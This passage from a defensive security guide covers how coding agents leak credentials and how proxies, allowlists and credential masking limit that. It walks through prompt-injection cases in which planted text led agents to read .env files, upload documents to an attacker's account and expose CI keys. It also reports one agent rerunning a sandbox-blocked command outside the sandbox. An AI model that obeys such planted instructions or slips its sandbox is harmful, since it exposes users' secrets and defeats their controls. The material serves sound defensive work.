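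Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) reports that Cline also treated `ping` as safe and ran it without approval. Mindgard found the flaw in August 2025 and published it in November.

Companies often look for data theft through DNS by counting lookups, but credentials are too short for this to work well. A classic GitHub access token has 40 characters, and each part of a domain name can hold 63, so the token fits in a single lookup. A one-megabyte file would need about 4,000 lookups, even if all 253 characters allowed in a name carried data. An alarm set at several hundred lookups of one domain would catch the file but miss the token, and lowering the limit to one would set it off constantly.

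Prevention works better. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can't send DNS requests directly, and the proxy looks up a name only after it passes the allowlist. A proxy that looked up names before checking them would leak any secret in the name, even if it then refused the connection. A container firewall has the same gap if it blocks unknown servers but lets the resolver look up any name, so its administrator should also restrict lookups to approved domains.

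### Images in the chat window

An agent's answer can also send data out if the program that displays it loads images from the web. Many chat windows display Markdown, a text format that can include an image by giving its address. The window requests the image as soon as the answer appears. Because an address can contain extra text, a planted instruction can make the model put a secret in it. The server receives the secret with the request, whether or not it returns an image.

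Embrace The Red's *Cline* demonstrated a leak through an image request in 2025. Without the user's approval, Cline read a file with planted instructions, then read the `.env` file and displayed an image whose address contained the secret. A shell sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the chat window made the request and no shell command was involved.

Turning off automatic approval limits which files an attacker can get Cline to read, but it doesn't protect a secret already in the conversation, such as a password in an error message the developer pasted. Protecting that secret requires changing how Cline displays images. It could load them only from trusted domains, ask before loading others, or load none at all. When Copilot Chat had the same flaw, GitHub blocked images from untrusted domains, as Willison explains in *GitHub Copilot Chat*. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering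 Fixed in Amp Code* describes the flaw in another coding agent, whose developers also fixed it.

Cline was slower to respond. Embrace The Red reported the flaw through the project's security page on 29 May 2025 and got no response. After 35 days, Cline acted on a public complaint that nobody was reading the reports, and the complaint was closed the same day, but no discussion of a fix followed. The flaw was still open when Embrace The Red published it more than 90 days after the report. Cline later said it was setting up a formal process for handling vulnerability reports. Cline users can test their version by having it display a harmless image from a server they control and checking whether the server receives a request.

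### Web tools and built-in browsers

An allowlist for shell commands doesn't cover Claude Code's web fetcher, and a request to read a page can carry data in its URL, as an image request can. A team should limit or deny the fetcher with permission rules too. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages. This makes the agent less likely to read pages an attacker has just written, but Codex switches to live results when the user gives it full access.

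Some products let the agent operate a browser. The Hacker News (2025) describes a flaw in Google's Antigravity editor that let a poisoned web page make the Gemini model collect credentials and code from the editor. A browser subagent, a helper directed by the main agent, then sent the data out by visiting a malicious site.

#### The October 2026 browser flaws

Built-in browsers can also leak files even if the agent sends nothing. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security published flaws in the browsers of five developer tools. An ordinary browser stops a web page from running commands, reading other files on the computer or faking the address bar. The vendors had loosened these rules so that the AI could preview projects and read open tabs (Zorz, 2026, *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*). In each product, one of the three protections failed.

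| Tool | What a page could do | Status on 30 October 2026 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Codex | Read the user's files and send them out | Not fixed; OpenAI said it was working on it |
| Visual Studio Code | Read the user's files and send them out | Not fixed; Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | Read the user's files and send them out | Anthropic had accepted a report, but hadn't said whether it had fixed the flaw |
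| Cursor | Pass instructions to the agent, which could run a command after one keypress | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address to the user and the agent | Fixed on 13 October, in version 1.1.29 |

In the first three, the attack begins with a project that looks like a financial report. The developer asks the agent to set it up, the agent offers a link to a page in the project, and the developer clicks it. Code in the page then searches the disk. On the researchers' machine, it found SSH keys, `.env` files and npm tokens, and sent them out. Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop had a check meant to confine the page to the project folder, but it didn't cover background scripts that the page started. Codex had no such check.

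The browser read and sent the secrets, so the shell's file limits and allowlist didn't apply. A developer could have configured everything in the previous sections correctly and still had an SSH key leaked.

Microsoft declined the report because Visual Studio Code asks users whether they trust a project before enabling its full features. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Help Net Security that developers always accept because the tools are unusable otherwise. Microsoft's position has some merit because a trusted project can also run code in other ways, but a developer who trusts a project hasn't knowingly agreed to let a report page read the whole disk. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and benefits from alarming findings, but OpenAI confirmed to The Register that it knew about the Codex flaw.

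In the Cursor flaw, the sandbox blocked the command, but the agent ran it again without the sandbox, even though the page contained no instruction to do so. A setting that forbids such retries, like the one in Claude Code, would prevent this.

*Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026) found no relevant fix in Visual Studio Code 1.144.0 or Codex 0.166.0, the versions current at the end of October. The release notes of later versions may show whether one has been added. Until then, Cornelißen advises against opening local pages from other people's projects in a built-in browser, because an ordinary browser restricts them much more. Cornelißen also recommends signing in to websites only in an ordinary browser, where a page can't falsify the address.

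### Leaving through an approved service

An allowlist can work as intended and still let data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, provided an example in January 2026. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine with a narrow allowlist, which has to include `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's service.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the flaw two days after Anthropic released a preview of the product:

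1. The user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user added a document from the internet that claimed to teach Cowork a useful skill. It contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
3. The user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the new skill.
4. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded a loan document through Anthropic's file service, using the attacker's key.
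5. The proxy found `api.anthropic.com` on the allowlist and let the upload through.
6. The document arrived in the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it.

Cowork never prompted the user for approval during the demonstration, which used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a different test, PromptArmor also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to send out customer records. Neither test leaked a password, and Cowork's design keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine. But the same route could have leaked a `.env` file in the shared folder.

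#### A known route

Anthropic was told about this route before Cowork existed. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described the same kind of upload from the code-running feature of Claude's chat service. Its author, Johann Rehberger, reported it to Anthropic on 25 October. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic closed the report as a model safety issue, then told Rehberger after publication that it was a security vulnerability.

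That first decision may help explain why the route was still open in January. Better training is the remedy if the problem is that the model obeys bad instructions, but if the problem is that the network allows uploads to anyone's account, the remedy is to change the proxy, which works whatever the model does.

#### The repair

Anthropic placed a second proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to its own service. Each Cowork session has its own access token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry that token. It rejects a request with an attacker's key even though the destination is approved. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from the web on the agent's behalf, since that would give the agent another way to bypass the allowlist.

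The check has to run inside the virtual machine because a request's origin is visible only there. On Anthropic's servers, an upload from Cowork with somebody else's key looks the same as an ordinary upload by the key's owner.

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations. Allowing a domain allows every function that an agent can reach there:

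| Domain | Why a team allows it | What else it permits |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `api.anthropic.com` | To use the model | Uploading files to any Anthropic account |
| `github.com` and its API | To download code | Creating public repositories, uploading code, commenting on issues and pull requests |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | To download packages | Publishing packages |
| A cloud storage domain | To read the team's own files | Writing to storage that belongs to other customers |

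Some of these functions require a login, but that gives limited protection. In the Nx case the malware used the victim's login, and in the Cowork case the attacker supplied one. A team should check whether a stranger could receive data through each domain on its allowlist. If so, the proxy has to check the account or the function as well as the domain name.

Anthropic also notes that the virtual machine and other established isolation tools held up across its products, but the proxy it had written itself failed. A team that writes its own proxy should expect mistakes in it and test uploads to approved domains as well as connections to forbidden ones.

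### Narrowing an allowed domain

Three common measures limit what an agent can do with an approved domain. Each stops some of the thefts described above.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Read-only HTTP methods | Most uploads, including those in the Cowork and Nx cases | Data in web addresses; name lookups | Breaks Git downloads and some searches |
| Package registries only | Connections to unknown servers and general-purpose sites | Publishing to the registry; malicious packages | New sources need approval |
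| Content inspection | Recognisable secrets; requests from the wrong account | Secrets with no known format | Certificates to install; some tools fail; the proxy handles every secret |

#### Read-only methods

Every web request has a method. GET fetches a page or file, while POST and PUT usually send data. Codex's cloud version, which runs tasks on OpenAI's servers, can restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, according to the May 2026 text of OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. That restriction would have blocked the Cowork upload and the creation of the Nx repositories.

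Restricting an agent to read-only methods wouldn't have blocked the Cline attack, because loading an image is a GET request and the secret was in the image's address. The restriction is therefore weak when the agent can contact any server. It is much stronger when combined with a short allowlist, because a secret in an address then reaches only servers run by approved companies, and the attacker would need a way to find out what requests those servers receive.

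Blocking POST requests breaks some tools that only read data. Git uses POST for part of an ordinary download over HTTPS, but a team can download the code before the agent starts. Many services also accept search queries only by POST. To enforce the rule on encrypted traffic, the proxy must decrypt it, because the HTTP method is encrypted too.

#### Package registries

Many agents need the network only to install packages, so their access can be limited to a list of package registries. This blocks a simple theft that sends credentials to an unknown server, but the protection depends on which domains are on the list. The "Common dependencies" preset in Codex's cloud version allows about 70 domains. Besides registries, they include `github.com`, `gitlab.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`, which offer far more than packages. A preset can also allow domains that its name doesn't suggest. *Hackers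 Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* (Underhill, 2025) notes that Claude's "Package managers only" setting also allowed `api.anthropic.com`, the domain used in Rehberger's attack.

Starting with an empty allowlist and adding the two or three registries a project uses takes longer, but each entry is then there for a reason. A stricter option is an internal mirror, a server that copies approved packages and accepts no uploads from agents. Someone has to maintain it, and developers have to wait when they need a package it lacks. A mirror that delays copying new versions by several days would also have kept out the malicious Nx releases, most of which npm removed within hours.

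Codex's cloud version limits leaks by separating setup from the agent's work. Setup scripts install packages with full internet access, and the agent then works offline by default. Setup scripts can use the secrets the team configures, and Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts. The agent can't leak them, but a malicious package could, because its installation script runs while both the secrets and the network are available. Teams should give the setup phase only the secrets it needs, such as a read-only token for private packages.

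#### Content inspection

A proxy that decrypts traffic can examine everything an agent sends. It presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. Programs accept the proxy's certificate only if someone has installed it on the machine, and some reject it even then.

A proxy can search outgoing requests for text that looks like a key. This catches accidents, such as an agent including a working token in a bug report. It is less dependable against an attacker because, like a secret scanner, it can miss passwords with no recognisable format. It also raises false alarms over test data and random identifiers. The proxy becomes an attractive target because every secret that the team's tools legitimately send passes through it.

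Checking who is making a request and what the request does is more reliable. The Cowork repair checks only whether the request carries the session's own token, regardless of what the files contain. A similar rule for a code-hosting service could allow uploads to the company's repositories and block the creation of new ones. Someone has to learn how each service's requests are structured and update the rules when that structure changes, so a team can start with the one or two approved services where strangers can receive data.

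In Claude Code, the experimental `network.tlsTerminate` setting makes the built-in proxy decrypt traffic, but Anthropic says it adds no content filtering. A team that wants to inspect traffic has to run its own proxy and enter its ports in the sandbox settings. Claude Code's own allowlist, approval prompts and local-address check don't apply to traffic through that proxy, so the team has to rebuild those protections in it. There are two ports, one for web traffic and one for other connections. A sandboxed command can use either, so if the team sets only one, traffic through the other follows different rules.

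## Letting the agent use a credential it never holds

A proxy that decrypts an agent's requests can also add credentials to them. The agent's commands then don't need the real secret, so an attacker who controls those commands can't send it out. This suits work that needs a credential, such as proposing code changes on GitHub or downloading private packages. Anthropic recommends the design for agents that call outside services, partly because the team can store its credentials in one place and log their use.

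### Masking in Claude Code

Claude Code's version of this is credential masking. According to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026, it works as follows:

1. The user lists a credential with the mode `mask` and names the hosts that may receive it.
2. Claude Code creates a placeholder for the session and gives it to sandboxed commands in place of the real value.
3. A command puts the placeholder in a request, as it would a real token, and sends the request to the sandbox's proxy.
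4. The proxy checks that the host is an allowed domain and decrypts the request.
5. If the host is also on the credential's own list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value.
6. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it on.

Decryption requires the `network.tlsTerminate` setting, which Anthropic's *Settings reference* still described as experimental in November 2026. If the user forgets it, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the secret stays safe. The `claude doctor` command warns about this mistake.

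#### A GitHub token limited to one host

Suppose a developer starts Claude Code from a terminal that holds a GitHub token in the variable `GH_TOKEN`. This configuration, in `~/.claude/settings.json`, lets commands use the token only at `api.github.com`:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["api.github.com", "registry.npmjs.org"],
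      "strictAllowlist": true,
      "tlsTerminate": {}
    },
    "credentials": {
      "envVars": [
        {
          "name": "GH_TOKEN",
          "mode": "mask",
          "injectHosts": ["api.github.com"]
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

| What a sandboxed command does | Result |
| :- | :- |
| Dumps its environment variables | The list shows the placeholder, which also goes into the prompt and transcript |
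| Asks `api.github.com` for the project's open issues | GitHub receives the real token and answers |
| Sends the token to `registry.npmjs.org` | npm receives the placeholder |
| Sends the token to a server that isn't on the allowlist | The proxy refuses the connection |

A thief who found the placeholder in a transcript couldn't log in to GitHub with it from another machine.

Without the `injectHosts` line, npm would receive the real GitHub token, because the proxy would insert it in requests to every allowed domain. In some configurations a project's settings file can add allowed domains, so a malicious project could add its author's server, which would then receive the token. Every mask entry should therefore list its hosts.

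Like `deny` entries, masking applies only to sandboxed commands. Hooks, local MCP servers, exempted commands and, on Linux, the built-in file-reading tool may still be able to get the real token from Claude Code's own environment. To keep the token from them too, a team has to store it outside the machine or container where the agent program runs.

A developer can test the configuration by setting `GH_TOKEN` to a made-up value and asking Claude to print the variable. If the made-up value appears, masking isn't working. A real token would end up in the transcript if the configuration were wrong.

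#### Files on Linux and macOS

Claude Code can also mask a credential inside a file. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, keeps its token in `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml` along with other settings. This entry, for the `sandbox.credentials.files` list, masks the token and leaves the rest readable:

```json
{
  "path": "~/.config/gh/hosts.yml",
  "mode": "mask",
  "extract": "oauth_token:\\s*(\\S+)",
  "onExtractNoMatch": "deny",
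  "injectHosts": ["api.github.com"]
}
```

The `extract` pattern marks the part of the file that is secret. Without it, Claude Code replaces the whole file with a placeholder, which works only if the file contains nothing but the secret.

| | Linux and WSL2 | macOS, with file limits on |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The pattern finds the token | Commands read a copy containing the placeholder | Commands can't read the file |
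| The pattern finds nothing, default setting | Commands can read the real file | Commands can't read the file |
| The pattern finds nothing, `onExtractNoMatch` set to `deny` | Commands can't read the file | Commands can't read the file |

The default is convenient when a credential may be absent but risky when it is present. If a new version of a tool renames the field that holds its token, the pattern stops matching and the sandbox exposes the file. Testing on a Mac wouldn't reveal this, because macOS blocks the file before the pattern runs. A team that shares settings between Macs and Linux machines should set `deny` and test on Linux.

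Each masking entry covers a single file. If an entry names a directory, a glob pattern, a file over 8 MiB or a file that isn't ordinary text, Claude Code blocks it instead of masking it. The built-in Read tool ignores masking. A `Read` permission rule can stop the tool from reading the file, but it may also block sandboxed commands from reading the masked copy. If a tool accepts its token in an environment variable, masking the variable avoids this conflict.

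#### Signed AWS requests

Most tokens are sent in the request itself, so a proxy can replace a placeholder with the real value. This doesn't work for an AWS secret key, because Amazon's tools don't send it. They use it to sign the contents of the request, then send the signature and an access key ID that identifies the key. A tool that has only a placeholder for the secret key computes a wrong signature, and the request doesn't contain the placeholder for the proxy to replace.

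Claude Code's proxy therefore signs the request again with the real pair of keys, which it looks up using the placeholder for the access key ID. The user has to mask both `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` and `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`. If the user masks only the secret, the proxy can't recognise the request, and AWS rejects it. Keys in variables with other names need an `awsPairs` entry that links them.

The proxy can't recompute the signatures on streaming uploads, presigned URLs or requests signed with a newer method called SigV4A, so work that relies on them fails. The failure of presigned URLs is also a safeguard, because a valid one gives access to anyone who holds it. An agent with the real keys could create one for an outsider, but an agent with only placeholders can't.

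#### Why a project can't turn masking on

Blocking a credential only reduces what commands can do, so Claude Code accepts `deny` entries from any settings file, including one in a downloaded project. A `mask` entry, however, lets the proxy send a real credential to a specified server. If a project could add one, its author could specify the developer's GitHub token and the author's own server, and the proxy would send the token there.

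Claude Code therefore accepts `mask` entries only from the user's settings, the organisation's managed settings or the command line. The same restriction applies to `tlsTerminate`, `awsPairs` and a setting that lets the proxy insert credentials into unencrypted requests. That last setting belongs only on a trusted test network, because anyone on the request's route could read the credential.

### Keeping the secret further away

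Other designs differ in where the real credential is while the agent works.

| Design | Where the real credential is | What the agent's commands get | Main gap |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code masking | In the agent program, on the developer's machine | A placeholder | Programs outside the sandbox |
| Claude Code's Git proxy | On Anthropic's servers | A limited credential or a placeholder | Covers GitHub only |
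| Docker Sandboxes | In the host's keychain | A placeholder | Secrets in project files |
| Codex cloud secrets | In the container during setup | Nothing | Copies that setup leaves behind |
| Short-lived, narrow token | With the agent | The real token | Theft and use before it expires |

#### The Git proxy in Claude Code on the web

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers. Git on that machine has a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the proxy verifies this credential and checks the operation, for example by confirming that an upload goes to the configured branch. The proxy then attaches the user's real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

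Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes two further limits. Git can push only to the session's current branch, and GitHub API requests can reach only repositories the user has attached to the session. These limits restrict what the agent can do with the token, which is also hidden from it.

When the proxy handles authentication, `GH_TOKEN` contains the text `proxy-injected`, and `gh` works without a real token. A script that needs to read a real token from the variable fails. The user can set one instead, but any command on the machine can then read it.

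Claude Code on the web has no secrets store, so an npm token or any other credential in its settings is an ordinary variable that anyone who uses the environment can read. Anthropic advises against putting credentials there.

The GitHub proxy also works independently of the session's network setting. An agent with network access set to "None" can still reach GitHub through it, so a team that wants to block all outbound data can't rely on that setting alone.

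#### Removing secrets before the agent starts

Codex cloud removes secrets after setup. This needs no decrypting proxy and works well for a token used only to download private packages.

Codex removes the secrets from the environment, but a setup script may already have copied them to disk. A sample script in Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Environments* (2026) saves a registry token in npm's configuration, where it remains after Codex removes the variable. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex caches the container's post-setup state for up to 12 hours, and Business and Enterprise users of the same environment share the cache. One developer's setup script could therefore leave a token where a colleague's agent can read it.

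The script can avoid this by writing the variable's name into npm's configuration instead of its value. npm looks up the token when needed and finds nothing once Codex has removed the variable. If a tool requires a stored value, the script should delete the file containing it before exiting. A team can test this by running setup with a dummy secret and asking the agent to search for it.

Once a secret is removed, the agent also can't use it for later work. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that secrets worked in the test terminal but weren't available in their tasks. Setting the credential as an ordinary variable would make it available, but the agent could then read it for the whole task.

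#### The host's keychain

Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a small virtual machine and keeps credentials on the developer's computer, the host. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that a proxy on the host looks up the credential in the operating system's keychain and adds it to the agent's request. The agent program runs inside the virtual machine, so it doesn't hold the real value, unlike Claude Code, which does hold it when it uses masking.

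The virtual machine is what protects the credential from the agent. The keychain wouldn't protect it from an agent running directly on the host, because such an agent may be able to run the same tools that fetch passwords for the developer. On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker stores the secrets in a file that any program with the user's access can open.

Docker's *Isolation layers* lists two gaps. The coding agent can still read files in the shared project folder, including `.env`, even in the mode that gives it a private copy of the repository to edit. Docker also forwards the host's SSH agent by default. This program holds private keys and signs login requests with them. Commands in the virtual machine can't copy the keys, but any of them can use the SSH agent to log in as the developer wherever the network rules permit. A developer who doesn't use Git over SSH in the sandbox should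 turn the forwarding off.

Password managers can now connect to agents too. 1Password describes an MCP server that lets Codex list the names of a project's secrets without receiving their values. Applications still get the values when they run, so an agent that can edit and run an application may be able to make it print those values.

#### Short-lived tokens with narrow rights

A simpler approach is to give the agent a real token with few permissions and a short lifetime. This needs no proxy, so it works with tools that masking would break.

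Expiry helps most against attackers who steal tokens and use them later. In the Nx case, an attacker used stolen GitHub tokens two and three days after the theft, when one-hour tokens would already have expired. Expiry helps much less against an automated attack, because a script can use a stolen token immediately.

Narrow rights limit the damage during that time. In OpenAI's service, for example, a program that runs an agent's commands receives a key that can connect environments but can't authorise any other API action. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* describes a user token that allows only what the user may do and the user's organisation has also granted to Mistral's app. A developer with access to fifty repositories can thus give the agent access to only one.

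#### The agent's own login

A proxy can also hold the agent's credential for its model provider, which would otherwise stay in the container with the agent. With Claude Code, a team can set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to the address of a proxy outside the container, which adds the API key and forwards the request. Claude Code sends these requests to the proxy unencrypted, so the proxy can add the key without decrypting them.

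Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* describes another method, in which the user starts Claude Code with an invalid API key and a decrypting proxy replaces it with a valid one on the way to Anthropic. Formal, which sells a proxy of this kind, found that Claude Code still required an ordinary sign-in first. Teams using this method should check that the sign-in leaves no working login in the container.

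### Misuse at an approved host

Hiding a credential from the agent doesn't prevent the agent from using it. Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent in the `GH_TOKEN` example to publish the project's private code. The agent sends `api.github.com` a request to create a public repository, then uploads the code. The host is on both lists, so the proxy inserts the real token and GitHub accepts the request, making the code public even though the token stays secret.

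The agent's legitimate work uses the same host, so preventing this takes limits on the token or checks on each request.

| Misuse | Token limited to one repository | Branch check on Git uploads | Read-only rule for the GitHub API |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reading the developer's other private repositories | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Creating a public repository | Prevents it, if the token has no account-wide rights | No effect | Prevents it |
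| Changing the main branch | No effect | Prevents it through Git, but not through the API | Prevents it through the API, but not through Git |
| Posting private data in the project's issues | Prevents it only if the token can't write to issues | No effect | Prevents it |

These measures work best together, as in GitHub's cloud agent. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, the Copilot cloud agent can access only the repository where it is working and can push to only one branch. A person decides whether to merge the result. In Claude Code's self-hosted environments, Anthropic leaves it to the organisation running the environment to set the rules for pushing, so the organisation can't assume that its proxy checks the branch.

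A branch check protects the main code from changes but doesn't keep data private. If the repository is public, anything the agent pushes to its own branch is public immediately. Data can also leak when a user attaches a private and a public repository to one session, because the agent can read from the private one and write to the public one. Giving each session a single repository avoids this.

Rules on commands can also miss some uploads. Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web* warns that denying the `git push` command may not stop every push, because the product also has built-in GitHub tools. A proxy handles the request whichever tool made it, as long as the tool's traffic goes through that proxy.

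In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, for example, a proxy lets an agent read from GitHub's API but refuses write requests. When the agent tries to save a file to a repository, the log records the refused method, the address and the rule. Codex's proxy gained similar abilities in May 2026. *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the proxy can match decrypted requests by method, path and headers, then change or remove headers before forwarding them.

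Such rules are especially useful when a service doesn't issue keys with limited permissions. According to Formal, Anthropic's administrative API keys carry all the permissions of the person who created them, so only something between the agent and the service can restrict them.

Expiry limits misuse only if the proxy stops renewing the credential. Docker's proxy can fetch a new token from a password manager or command-line tool whenever its copy gets too old, after 55 minutes by default. The agent therefore keeps its access after the old token expires, until the sandbox stops or someone removes the stored secret. Docker applies that removal to running sandboxes without a restart.

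### What these designs cost

Some tools don't work with a decrypting proxy. On macOS, programs written in Go, such as `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform`, may fail to verify certificates inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic usually recommends running them outside the sandbox, where masking no longer protects the credentials they use. The JavaScript package manager Bun has known problems behind the proxy of Claude Code on the web. Node.js's built-in `fetch` ignores proxy settings by default, but versions 24 and later have an option to respect them.

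Claude Code can mask the password inside a `DATABASE_URL`, but the proxy can restore it only in web requests, so masking helps only with databases that accept queries as web requests. Most don't, and for those a test database with an unimportant password is still better.

The proxy can also expose a secret. A service may repeat a request's headers in an error message, which would return the inserted credential to the agent. Docker's proxy masks custom secrets (those outside its built-in services) when it finds them in responses, but Docker warns that the proxy can't recognise every way a service might transform a value. The proxy also replaces placeholders for these secrets only in chosen request headers. If a proxy replaced them in the body too, an agent that pasted a placeholder into a public comment would publish the real token. A team can test a proxy with a made-up token and a test server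 before relying on it.

The code that handles credentials before the agent starts can also have flaws. *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Credentials via Command Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that the security company BeyondTrust found one in how Codex created tasks, which could expose users' GitHub tokens. OpenAI received a report of the flaw in December 2025 and had fixed it by late January, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Codex flaw let attackers steal GitHub access tokens through command injection*. A token limited to one repository would have exposed less, so a credential needs narrow rights even if a proxy hides it.

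A team can avoid decryption by giving the agent a custom tool, such as an MCP server, that runs outside the agent's environment and makes the authenticated request itself. The tool can offer only a single action, such as opening a pull request in one repository. Someone has to write and maintain a tool for each service, and each tool has to check its inputs, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls its requests to the tool.

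Removing a token after setup is usually enough if the token only downloads packages. A proxy is more worthwhile for a credential that the agent needs throughout its work and that would do serious damage if stolen, such as one that can change a company's code. Teams that build their own agent platforms can use a ready-made version. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes one in which code outside the sandbox holds the secret and adds it to requests to services such as GitHub.

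## Agents in build pipelines

Teams also run coding agents on build servers to sort bug reports, review proposed changes or fix failing tests. No developer is present to answer an approval prompt, and on a public project anyone with an account can write text that the agent will read.

### What starts a pipeline and what it holds

A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that test, package or publish software. GitHub calls its pipeline service GitHub Actions. A file in the repository, called a workflow, lists the jobs and the events that start them. A workflow that answers bug reports might run like this:

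1. A user opens an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request.
2. GitHub starts a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, and gives the job the secrets that the workflow names.
3. The job downloads the project's code and starts the agent with the issue's text in its prompt.
4. The agent reads code, runs commands and writes a reply.
5. The job posts the reply, and GitHub deletes the machine.

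According to Microsoft (2026), a runner may hold a GitHub token for the repository, cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and keys for outside services. Many of these are environment variables. Deleting the runner doesn't protect a secret that the agent has already posted.

The event that triggers a job determines who can start it and whether it gets secrets. Outsiders usually send pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from a fork, their own copy of the repository.

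| Event on a public repository | Who can cause it | Can the job get the project's secrets? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| New issue or comment | Anyone with an account | Yes |
| Pull request from a fork, `pull_request` trigger | Anyone with an account | Not by default |
| Pull request from a fork, `pull_request_target` trigger | Anyone with an account | Yes |
| Manual start | People with write access | Yes |

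GitHub made many changes to Actions in the year to October 2026 (Houwing, 2026, *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*), so a team should check the current rules for each trigger it uses.

Anyone can read the workflow files in a public repository, so an attacker can see which events trigger the agent, which tools it has and the names of its secrets. Attackers already use these triggers in bulk. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments sent to 61 repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September. In November, TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported pull requests from 4,837 stolen accounts to 61,764 repositories. These campaigns targeted ordinary automation, but an agent triggered by the same events is just as easy to reach.

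### How outsiders got agents to reveal keys

In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control", which worked on three agents that run on GitHub. Each agent read text from an outsider while running on a machine that held the project's credentials. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's report. Microsoft found a related flaw in a fourth product, Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code inside a workflow.

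| Product | What the outsider needed | What the agent exposed | Vendor's response |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code Security Review | To open a pull request where the job receives secrets | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Blocked one command, updated the documentation and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | To open an issue and comment on it | Gemini API key | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
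| GitHub Copilot agent | To file an issue that a maintainer then assigned to Copilot | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | Closed the report, then reopened it and paid $500 |
| Claude Code Action | To post text where the workflow accepts users without write access | Anthropic API key | Fixed on 5 May 2026, in Claude Code 2.1.128 |

The outsider didn't need write access to the repository in any of these cases. The Copilot attack did need a maintainer's help, but the maintainer couldn't see the malicious instructions on the page because GitHub didn't display that part of the issue. Anyone who assigns a stranger's issue to an agent should read the issue's raw text first.

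Claude Code Security Review had few internal protections. It put the pull request's title directly into the prompt, didn't limit the agent's tools and passed on every environment variable. Copilot had more protections. It removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, scanned changes for secrets and restricted network connections. But a shell command could still read the secrets from the main Copilot process and an MCP server.

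Claude Code Action had the same weakness in a different tool. When users without write access could trigger it, it automatically sandboxed shell commands and scrubbed their environment variables. But the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could still read the API key from the main process's environment variables. Microsoft reported this on 29 April, and six days later Anthropic changed the tool to refuse to read sensitive files in `/proc`.

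Blocking particular files or commands closes the known route to a secret but leaves the secret on the machine. Guan raises this objection to Anthropic's first fix, which blocked a command for listing processes even though other commands could get the same information.

The vendors don't promise that their agents will withstand such attacks. Anthropic said that Claude Code Security Review "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub called the exposure of Copilot's environment variables a known architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict it. Vendors may also not announce a flaw. Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and changed its documentation but published no advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Teams that relied on security advisories would not have learned of the problem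 until Guan disclosed it about six months later.

Most of this evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations, but Microsoft also saw injection attempts in public repositories. In one, an attacker wrote an issue instructing an agent to add a hidden script to a documentation site. If someone had merged the change, the script would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft thinks the attacker was testing on a copy of a well-known project. Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, an earlier study by Aikido Security, found at least five Fortune 500 companies with vulnerable agent pipelines.

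### Trust that carries over between stages

Elad Meged of Novee Security presented further flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Meged attacked the tools in their vendors' own repositories, using the default configurations, which ruled out customer misconfiguration as the cause. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that in all three tools, one part of the program marks something as safe, and a later part relies on that mark to do something more powerful.

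Anthropic had to patch Claude Code's GitHub Action repeatedly:

- The action checked shell commands in 23 ways before running them. One Git option passed as harmless text, but Git treated it as the path of a program to run, so an attacker could run any code.
- Anthropic then took away the shell. Meged got secrets out through read commands that the program approved automatically.
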